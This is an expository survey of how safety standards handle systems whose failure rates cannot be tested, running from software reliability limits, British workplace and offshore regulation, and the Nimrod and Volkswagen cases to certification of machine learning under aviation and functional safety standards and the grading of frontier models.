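After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is one half, and the chance that it will run for another million is about one in 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours has to see a billion first. An observer may start with more confidence, perhaps because an experienced team wrote the software, but then nearly all the final confidence comes from that starting belief. Someone who needs even odds of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe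 in the million before the test begins.

### What the calculation assumes

The three-billion-hour figure holds only if every hour is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. A developer who replays 1,000 recorded flights a million times accumulates an enormous number of hours but learns only about those 1,000 flights. If the chance of failure changes during a flight, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes even longer.

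The test must also resemble real use. If an autopilot fails only when two sensors ice over within the same minute, and the test flights never include that event, the autopilot will pass however long the test lasts. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. At the time, nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another.

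Finally, the software must stay the same. Once a developer changes it, the test results apply only to the earlier version. A repair may remove one fault and introduce a worse one, and there is no upper limit to how much worse. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair.

In practice, developers repair faults, and engineers use statistical models to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. These models work for modest targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns. In test data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so testers then have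 to search for rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs and estimated that one of them would need 23 repairs to reach their target, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Backups help engineers support very low failure rates for hardware, but they do not solve the problem for software. The software equivalent is to have three teams write separate versions and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻²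 per hour.

Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every team. Although testing can disprove independence for unreliable programs, it cannot confirm it for very reliable ones. If independence implies one joint failure in ten billion hours and the true rate is one in ten million, a 100-year test would still have a better than 90% chance of finding no joint failures.

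### Why standards check practices

An assessor therefore cannot test an outcome-based requirement of one failure per billion hours, but can check within weeks whether the developer has traced every requirement to its code and achieved the required test coverage. When a failure is extremely rare, a testable standard must require something that an assessor can observe before people depend on the system, such as a design feature, a document or a method of work. This is the strongest argument for prescription, and it does not depend on regulators knowing better than developers.

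Butler and Finelli described a bind in which one must either lower the target until it can be measured or give up on measurement. Aviation regulators kept the target for the aircraft's systems and gave up on measurement for the software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their own paper and recalled how they had paraphrased DO-178B. Their paraphrase was that, since developers cannot prove the required failure rate, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called the paraphrase a caricature.

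The argument explains why assessors look at practices, but it is not evidence that the practices work. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much even a perfect record could prove. Suppose that a development method has produced n products, all of which met the target. For an observer who began with no opinion, the probability that the next product will meet it too is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

After ten successes, the probability that the next product meets its target is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it misses. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 would take 998 successes. For ultra-reliable software, nobody could be sure that the earlier products were successes without watching each of them for billions of hours.

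By 2011 the evidence had hardly improved. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what they could claim about failures after following the practices for a given safety integrity level. Nobody was systematically recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Faster computers allowed much longer simulated tests, but the test equipment and the program judging the results might not be reliable enough. Targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier.

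Some engineers used the 1993 argument to defend DO-178B, reasoning that nobody can blame a standard for omitting an impossible test. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, and wanted developers to state openly how little confidence the evidence supports, so that society could decide whether to accept a less demanding target, at least early in a system's life. They thought schemes based on compliance alone give companies little incentive to learn whether the required practices work.

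The limit also doesn't apply to every safety system. An emergency shutdown system acts only on demand, and engineers can simulate demands quickly. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure give 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in 1,000. Similarly, if the hospital assistant that proposes doses processed 30,000 representative patient records without proposing a dangerous dose, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it does so for fewer than one record in 10,000.

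In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that developers should measure software reliability where they can. Standards are unlikely to require measurement because it is impractical in many other cases, so a developer that only follows the standard may miss an opportunity to reduce risk.

### The Robens report and the case against detailed rules

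In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in northern England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. In the lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen (1996), a senior Scottish judge, uses this law as an example of a specific duty that applies to everyone. An inspector can check compliance by counting the shafts. Cullen says the advantages of such rules are that people know what the law requires, and inspectors can detect breaches more easily and treat companies more consistently.

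Britain went on legislating in this way for a century, usually after an accident. By 1970 it had nine main groups of workplace safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, yet about 1,000 people still died at work each year. That year the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the system. Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, sets out the findings of its 1972 report:

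- New factory and office regulations had recently taken an average of five years from first draft to final text. One had taken 15 years.
- The rules concentrated on physical conditions, such as machine guards and ventilation, and neglected training, supervision and the organisation of work.
- The sheer quantity of law encouraged apathy, because people came to see safety as a matter for outside inspectors.
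- In five out of six accidents reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific regulation.

The last figure may mean that the rules missed most of the real dangers, as the committee believed, or that they worked well against the dangers they covered, so that most of the remaining accidents had other causes. Either way, legislators would have struggled to write a detailed rule for every remaining cause, particularly poor supervision.

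The Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, initially opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care. It also wanted more inspectors and higher fines. According to the historian Chris Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes, the committee appears to have dismissed these two demands quickly. Britain therefore never found out how well the old rules would have worked with stronger enforcement.

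Parliament adopted most of the committee's approach in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure the safety of their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". A judge had explained in 1949 that this phrase allows an employer to leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is a principle, so two competent inspectors could disagree about whether an employer has met it.

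The Act added approved codes of practice to provide more certainty. An employer may depart from a code, but if prosecutors prove that it did, the court presumes guilt unless the employer shows that it complied with the law another way. The code gives inspectors something specific to check, and employers can still use a better method if they are prepared to defend it.

### Piper Alpha and the spread of safety cases

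On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry took 13 months and made 106 recommendations. Vielvoye (1990) summarised its report. Night-shift workers had tried to start a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from its relief line. The cover fitted in the valve's place leaked, and the escaping fuel exploded. The platform had a permit system to prevent such misunderstandings, but workers did not follow it properly, and managers took the absence of complaints as a sign that it worked.

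Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988, the second time only weeks before the disaster. The inquiry found their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". The inspectors had missed obvious faults, partly because the inspectorate was understaffed and had poor guidance. Inspectors this stretched would probably have struggled under any system, so the disaster is not clear evidence against prescriptive rules. But the inquiry also criticised the rules themselves for imposing solutions instead of objectives and for falling behind the technology. Under them, companies could put compliance ahead of safety and had little encouragement to try something better.

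The inquiry's main remedy was the safety case, a document in which each operator must show that it has identified the major hazards on its installation and has adequate systems to control them. Onshore chemical plants had prepared such documents since the 1980s, after disasters at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy, but the regulator did not formally approve them. Offshore, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, must accept the case before an installation may operate. Cullen points out that prosecutors can charge an operator that does not follow the procedures in its own safety case. Inspectors therefore do have specific requirements to check, although the operator writes them for a single installation.

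Lord Cullen wanted to keep some prescriptive rules. The inquiry asked for lifeboats with room for 150% of the crew and smoke hoods that last at least ten minutes. Soon after the disaster, the government had also ordered companies to install emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. In the 1996 lecture, Cullen argued that whether to use a prescriptive rule depends on whether there is only one acceptable way to achieve the objective.

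Hansard (1996), the record of the UK Parliament, lists four new sets of offshore regulations since the inquiry. Other sectors and countries followed. British railways had safety case regulations by 1994. Australia first chose prescriptive rules for its offshore industry but largely replaced them after Piper Alpha, according to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) provides the best early evidence on results. On 13 installations, the estimated number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, once operators had carried out the improvements in their safety cases. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The industry spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance up to the end of 1995.

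However, these are the operators' own estimates of risk, not counts of deaths. HSE also accepted that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to the inquiry. There is better evidence that HSE examined the documents seriously. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance.

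### Failures under goals, tests and safety cases

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with an outcome-based code under the Building Act 1991. Exterior walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and structural framing had to last at least 50 years. Builders began to fix plaster-like cladding directly to timber frames, without a gap to let water drain away, and many used untreated timber. Local councils and private certifiers approved the houses. Water got trapped behind the cladding and rotted the frames.

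In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. A 50-year durability requirement has the same weakness as a one-in-a-billion failure rate, because nobody can observe the result when the building inspector has to decide. The certifiers had to judge whether an unfamiliar wall would last, and often judged wrongly. A national timber standard, which the authorities accepted as one way of meeting the code, also contributed by permitting untreated framing. The government later required treated timber again and called for drainage gaps behind cladding on riskier designs.

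The US limits on car exhaust were much easier to test. They were numerical, and laboratories measured emissions while the car followed a fixed driving pattern, so two assessors would have agreed on the verdict. But in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars controlled their emissions fully only during the test, and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

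Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A test that the developer could not predict would have been harder to cheat. The EPA's case also relied on a prescriptive rule banning "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving. The outcome-based limit needed this rule because laboratory tests alone could not reveal the deception.

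The British military found that safety cases can fail in a different way. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work had taken nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

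*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry report, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. The people who prepared it treated the task as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that the Nimrod, which had flown for 30 years, was safe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts that many of the ministry's other safety cases were also too long. Critics of prescriptive rules had complained of box-ticking for decades, but it also occurred here, under the approach that was supposed to prevent it.

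### The dispute among researchers

Coglianese and Lazer, who studied management-based regulation in the food industry, say the choice of rule depends on whether the regulator can measure results and whether the regulated firms are alike.

| | Firms are alike | Firms differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator can measure results** | Outcome-based or prescriptive | Outcome-based |
| **Regulator cannot measure results** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

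This scheme explains much of the history. Aircraft software falls in the bottom left cell, since its failure rate cannot be measured and a few companies make very similar products. Rushby notes that a uniform standard suits aircraft but might not suit medical devices, which vary much more. North Sea platforms differ in age, layout and equipment, and their worst accidents are rare, so safety cases are a reasonable choice. Even there, in a survey by university researchers for HSE, one manager complained about having to produce separate safety cases for installations with identical designs. Under the scheme, New Zealand should not have used an outcome-based rule, because the regulator could not measure the outcome in time.

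However, the scheme leaves out how well anyone understands the causes of failure. When firms are similar and results can't be measured, a regulator can prescribe a useful practice only if somebody knows of one. The Volkswagen case also shows that a measurable result is not enough if the company can tell when the regulator is measuring.

Software researchers disagree about what assessors should examine. Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues, in *Software Certification* (2011), asked whether there is a case against safety cases, which had become popular and in some places mandatory. Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues had also criticised the usual alternative, checking how a company develops its software, in their 2010 slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*. They wrote that "We check process because we can", and argued that a good process is essential for the company but should be irrelevant to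 certification.

Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford would prefer assessors to examine the product. Their paper *On Software Certification* begins with a baby walker, which has to pass precisely defined tests with measurable results. Other branches of engineering typically certify products this way, and doing the same for software would give assessors testable requirements without dictating how a company works.

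If a baby walker's frame survives a heavy load, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will survive a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. A program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that is almost identical, so passing a test under harsh conditions doesn't guarantee good performance under mild ones. Product tests are still valuable for software, but a small set of them cannot support a claim about extremely rare failures.

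Hawkins, Habli and colleagues compared safety cases with prescriptive software certification in 2013 and treated the two as complementary. Rushby's analysis helps explain how they could complement each other. The experts who write a standard discuss which evidence would justify confidence in a typical system, so in effect they construct a generic safety case, though they usually publish the list of evidence without the argument behind it. An individual safety case includes the argument and can fit the system more closely, which may give stronger assurance at lower cost. But fewer people examine it, and assessors may find it hard to judge if the design is new. A developer could follow the standard and also explain why its evidence is sufficient for their system.

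DO-178C lies between the two approaches, since it fixes objectives and evidence but leaves many methods open. The history of formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, shows how much the wording matters. DO-178B already allowed alternative methods in principle, but much of its text on verification used the word "test", so companies that used proofs had difficulty getting credit for them. A supplement to DO-178C sets conditions for proofs. For example, the analysis may raise false alarms but must not miss an error of the kind it looks for. An assessor can check that condition, and the developer can choose any proof technique that meets it. DO-178C and its supplements took more than six years to agree.

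### When a testable requirement has to be prescriptive

A requirement must be prescriptive to be testable when nobody can measure the outcome before people depend on the system and no shorter test can replace that measurement. This is true of software that may fail at most once in a billion hours, and of a wall that must last 50 years. A requirement can specify the outcome itself when assessors can measure it in a reasonable time, as they can with exhaust emissions or a shutdown system's response to several thousand simulated demands. Assessors have to make these measurements under realistic conditions that the developer cannot recognise or prepare for, and repeat them when the system changes.

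Even when the outcome can't be measured, a standard can leave some choice of method, as long as it specifies what the assessor will examine and what counts as a pass. The assessor might examine a physical feature, such as a second mine shaft, or evidence that developers can produce in several ways, as in DO-178C. A general duty to manage risk can also lead to testable requirements once a company has committed in writing to particular controls. But the assessor still has to decide whether those controls are adequate, and that judgement can go badly wrong, as it did with Nimrod.

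A testable practice is worth requiring only if there is reason to think it reduces harm. Mining law could require a second shaft because everyone understood how the men at Hartley had died. In a young industry with few investigated accidents, regulators have much less evidence, and a precise rule may require every company to do something useless. Britain's approved codes of practice partly address this by letting the regulator specify the best practice it knows while allowing a company to use another if it can prove that the alternative is as good. This puts the burden of proof on the company, but assessing that proof raises the same problem as assessing a safety case.

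## Machine learning under the existing assurance levels, 2020 to 2026

Under DO-178C and IEC 61508, an assessor examines written requirements, the code that implements them and the tests that exercise the code. In machine learning, a training algorithm uses examples to set the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so developers do not write most of what an assessor would examine. Since about 2020, engineers and standards bodies have been working out how much of these standards applies to machine learning and what assessors could examine instead.

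### What an assessor can no longer check

Suppose a car has to brake for pedestrians. In ordinary software, engineers would write down what counts as a pedestrian, and programmers would implement that description piece by piece. With machine learning, engineers collect images, label the pedestrians in them and let a training algorithm adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The labelled images and the formula that penalises wrong answers replace the specification.

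In January 2024, ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, whose text also appears as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the report, it is difficult even to list the cases that a requirement to detect every pedestrian must cover, such as a person in a wheelchair. If the training images include no wheelchairs, the model may never learn to recognise one, and the requirements document will not reveal the gap.

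The link between requirements and code also disappears. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022) consider it practically impossible to work out which weights perform which function. A reviewer therefore cannot find the part of the model that handles wheelchairs, or look for parts that do something nobody asked for. Repairs are harder to check too. Engineers usually design safeguards in ordinary software to be tested separately, but adding training images to deal with one hazard may weaken what a model had learned about another, according to TR 5469.

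Structural coverage fails in a different way. In the thrust reverser example, MC/DC exposed the faulty "or" because the program had a decision to test. A neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, and its behaviour depends on the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of the code. Two assessors would agree that such a network met the coverage requirement, but they would learn almost nothing about whether it works.

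These problems mainly affect the model itself. An annex to TR 5469 reviews the technique tables in IEC 61508 row by row and finds that most of the techniques still apply to the rest of an AI system. Coding standards, for example, suit the software libraries that carry out the network's arithmetic but are very difficult to apply to the trained model.

### The IEC 61508 entry on artificial intelligence

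One row in those tables, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", mentions AI by name. It is in a table on software architecture, and IEC 61508 rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Engineers have disagreed about whether this advice covers AI in general.

Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, interpret IEC 61508 broadly. They write that the standard advises against AI at safety integrity level 2 and above because AI may make a system less predictable and harder to understand and test. In their view, the standard "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures and has influenced equally rigid standards for railways, the process industry and machinery.

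Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the entry more narrowly. They quote its accompanying description, which concerns AI that supports "fault forecasting (calculating trends), fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions". The next row gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. They conclude that the entry was meant for AI that reacts to faults in a control system, which could make the system unpredictable. On this reading, the entry does not address a model that performs the control function itself, because such a model is not reacting to a fault.

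The narrower reading fits the wording better, although the description goes a little beyond fault correction. The rating is also advice, not a prohibition. But the concerns that Sovrano and Masetti list apply to a neural network wherever it is used in the system, and even if this row does not rule out a neural network, the developer still has to satisfy the rest of the standard. TR 5469 states that the entry is under review for a future edition of IEC 61508.

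### The same level whatever the technology

Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the safety integrity level belongs to the function. To set the level, engineers ask what would happen if the control system misbehaved and what else could prevent the harm. They treat the system as a black box, so it doesn't matter whether it contains relays, hand-written code or a neural network. A nursing robot that gives patients medicine would certainly need a level, while an assistance system that a person can always override would normally not. Exempting the assistance system assumes that the person will notice its errors, as the developer of the hospital assistant had to assume its pharmacists would.

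TR 5469 takes the same position on the assurance level, but the way a developer shows that the system has reached it changes. Braband and Schäbe propose treating a trained model as a statistical model that gives wrong answers at some rate, and counting those errors toward the limit on random dangerous failures, which IEC 61508 otherwise applies only to hardware. If a function is allowed one dangerous failure in ten million hours, that limit would cover hardware failures and model errors combined.

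To claim a rate, the developer has to know that the model is of a suitable kind and that the training data resemble the situations it will meet. Braband and Schäbe use four small data sets, which the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973, to illustrate why a good score is not enough. The standard statistics of the four sets agree to at least two decimal places, but a straight line describes only one of them well. The others contain a curve, an outlier and a badly designed sample, which the statistics do not reveal.

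The developer could instead rely on experience in service, but for SIL 4 that would take about 300 million hours without a failure. Braband and Schäbe therefore want assessors to analyse the model itself. In 2020 they knew of no complete safety argument that had been published for any AI application.

### From a permitted failure rate to a model error rate

An assessor who accepts that a model has an error rate needs to know what rate is low enough. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derived an acceptable error rate for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera watches for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. Pilots still have to look out for the signs, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

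1. Engineers divide the permitted failures among the parts of the system. Signs that the detector misses may account for 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight.
2. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure. The detector may miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one time in 5,000.
3. The detector analyses 12 images while there is still time to stop. It confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them, so it misses the sign only if it fails on seven or more.
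4. If it fails on each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of

C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which lowers the chance of missing a sign to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. On these assumptions, a model that fails on one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

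Pai assumes that the camera works and sends its images without errors, and that nothing else in view resembles the sign. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent from one image to the next, because all 12 images show the same sign within a few seconds. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the model fails on all 12 images together, and a model with a 10% error rate misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The formula's very low miss rates depend on independence. For example, it implies that a model that fails on one image in 50 would miss only about one sign in a billion, since the largest term of the sum is then 792 × 0.02⁷ × 0.98⁵ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

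Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets requirements and that developers must verify the detector on realistic sequences of images. That is reasonable as long as the assessor tests the limit for whole signs as well as the limit for single images, since a detector could meet the single-image limit and fail the whole-sign limit. About 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss would give 95% confidence that the detector meets the one-in-5,000 limit. A test of that size is feasible for a minor failure condition, but the same method would require billions of approaches for a catastrophic one.

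Pai also calculates how many test images a developer needs. For 99.9% confidence that the measured error rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, the number is

ln(2/0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400.

The images have to be independent and representative of real use, so 12 consecutive frames of one sign do not count as 12.

Competent engineers can reach different figures for the same system. An earlier study of the braking system, which used a cruder approximation, allowed an error rate of 0.19 per image, with a sign confirmed after five detections. By Pai's formula, a detector built to those figures would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the limit. A standard that required developers to derive an error rate would therefore have to specify the method or have someone check the derivation.

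Pai expects aviation authorities to require a failure rate as well as an assurance level for machine learning components. The severity of a failure would then determine both how often a component may fail and which practices its developers must follow.

### What the new documents ask for

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. No known method does this for Class III. A second scale describes what the AI does.

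| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically, for example in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop the system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop the system, but the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
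| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have isolated it |

If the hospital relies on the separate blocking program to stop overdoses, the model that proposes doses would probably be at level C, since it affects how often that program has to act. The safety integrity level still accounts for severity, which neither scale measures. The two detailed examples in TR 5469, a car's camera system and a warehouse robot's protective stop, are both at A1 and in Class II. The boundary between Classes II and III is open to dispute, because one assessor may accept a set of additional methods that another considers inadequate.

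For every usage level except D, the classification table allows only models that learn during development and not in service. An assessor can test this by checking that the weights do not change. The technical report also advises developers to have test data for every safety-relevant scenario in their hazard analysis, which an assessor can check. But it says the data for each dangerous situation should be "both sufficiently large and sufficiently diverse", and two assessors could easily disagree about that. ISO and IEC's drafting rules ban such vague wording in requirements, but the ban does not apply here because a technical report sets no requirements. One of the report's examples is much more precise. It has two people independently label each image and a third relabel a random 10%.

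Requirements are supposed to follow in TS 22440, a multi-part technical specification. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, part 1 will contain requirements for processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Developers are to use it with existing functional safety standards. It will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence*. Unlike the report, the specification can use "shall", so it will have to state how much data is sufficient or who decides.

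Carmakers have had a separate document for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than an international standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers use it alongside ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers shortcomings in a system that has no fault. ISO 21448 would apply, for example, to a camera system that works as designed but cannot detect a dark coat at night. ISO has since registered a project for ISO 8800-1, which will define the vocabulary for a full series of standards.

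PAS 8800 recommends that developers derive the safety requirements for an AI system from six sources, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists:

- the functions the system has to perform
- the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have assigned to it
- the definition of the inputs it may receive
- desired safety properties
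- safety analyses of the AI system
- shortcomings that appear in operation

An assessor can check that the developer used all six and can trace each requirement back to a source. Whether the requirements are strict enough is a matter of judgement, as with a safety case. The PAS 8800 process begins with a safety argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and the corresponding tests up the other. EASA's W-shaped process adds steps in the middle for training the model and verifying both the learning process and the result. In 2024, the agency published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. A proposed Issue 3, extending the guidance from machine learning to AI in general, was still open for consultation when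 Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) wrote *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

Objective LM-04 in Issue 2 requires a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. An assessor can check the calculation, but EASA accepts that limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large neural networks. Issue 3 would split the objective into a limit the developer estimates before training and one it establishes afterwards. Objective LM-10 requires developers to verify the trained model against its requirements. If the requirement is a number, such as Pai's limit of one failed image in ten, two assessors can agree on whether the model passes once they agree that the test images are representative.

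Industry is writing its own aviation standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming, after its publication date had slipped several times. Researchers have already matched evidence for a collision avoidance system to the draft's learning assurance objectives. The evidence includes performance measurements and mathematical proofs of how the network handles new inputs. Assessors could test this evidence because, unlike a camera system, the collision avoidance system had a table giving the correct answer for every combination of inputs it was designed for.

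### Certification studies and the barrier at higher levels

Developers do not have to wait for ED-324 if a failure would be minor. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a neural network could satisfy every DO-178C objective at level D. In their scheme, engineers train the network as part of designing the whole system, freeze its weights and hand it to the software team as a set of detailed requirements. The network consists of simple arithmetic, so programmers can implement it exactly. Nobody can trace these requirements to particular functions, but level D does not require that, because the objectives for detailed requirements begin at level C. The software team still has to test the network against general requirements, such as how reliably it must recognise a sign.

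The argument is sound as a reading of DO-178C, but it depends on level D not requiring anyone to understand how the software works internally. That is acceptable when a failure only slightly increases the crew's workload. The analysis excludes models that continue to learn in service, and it shows only that certification is possible, since no authority certified a system as part of the study.

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for level D systems. Assessors and automated checks rate development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management, and the weighted average of these ratings is a score out of 100, where 80 to 89 means "strong assurance". The case study was a system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. Its performance declined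 on noisy images, users found its decisions hard to interpret in fast-changing situations, and there was no structured process for updates after certification.

An average can hide such weaknesses. With equal weights, a system that scored 100 for three processes and 20 for verification would total 80 and earn "strong assurance". Under DO-178C, a developer cannot make up for a missed objective by doing well on another. The standard would also need to specify the weights, or two assessors could reach different totals from the same evidence.

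Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional aviation standards up to level C in selected applications, including a runway sign classifier. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level. The reasons follow from DO-178C's requirements at each level. From level C upward, developers must show that the detailed requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and that tests cover them. Levels B and A add more demanding structural coverage, but meeting that requirement can show little about how a network behaves. The permitted failure rates are also far lower than testing on sample images can demonstrate.

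Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of this evidence. A tool called Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early neural networks for collision avoidance, but its computing time grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison of several tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

Christensen and colleagues tried a different solution, called a Safety Net, on simplified versions of ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system that tells pilots how to steer clear of other aircraft. Engineers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table, but even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 gibibytes, and current flight computers have a few hundred megabytes. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space. The researchers ran their networks on every entry and, wherever a network was wrong, stored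 the correct answer in a second, smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks gave the right answer for 99.65% of entries, and the whole system took up 4.76 mebibytes. For vertical manoeuvres, the figures were 97.77% and about 223 mebibytes. The combined system, which adds a table of corrections to the networks, agrees with the original table on every entry, so an assessor can repeat the comparison and get a definite pass or fail. If a network were less accurate, the system would need a larger table of corrections but would still match the original table.

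The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft are usually between points, and the system uses the nearest one. The test versions are also much smaller than the real system. Each horizontal network handled 53,792 situations, while a comparable part of the full system for drones would have about 1.2 billion. More fundamentally, the method needs a complete list of correct answers, and nobody can write one for every image of a pedestrian or every patient record that a hospital assistant might read.

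## Severity levels for frontier models, 2022 to 2026

Assurance levels apply to particular functions, such as steering or emergency shutdown, but a frontier model has no fixed function. One customer may use it to draft letters and another to write software for a power company, and the developer may never learn of either use. Since 2022, researchers and AI companies have therefore tried grading models by the harm they could do, the abilities they show in tests, or the computing power used to train them.

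### What triggers a level

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) grades the severity of harm for users of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was then in draft. Its scale closely follows one that NIST had already published, but broadens harm to the nation into harm to society as a whole and adds factors that could make the consequences severe or catastrophic. One danger it describes is that many sectors could come to depend on the same general-purpose model, so that a single weakness would cause failures in all of them.

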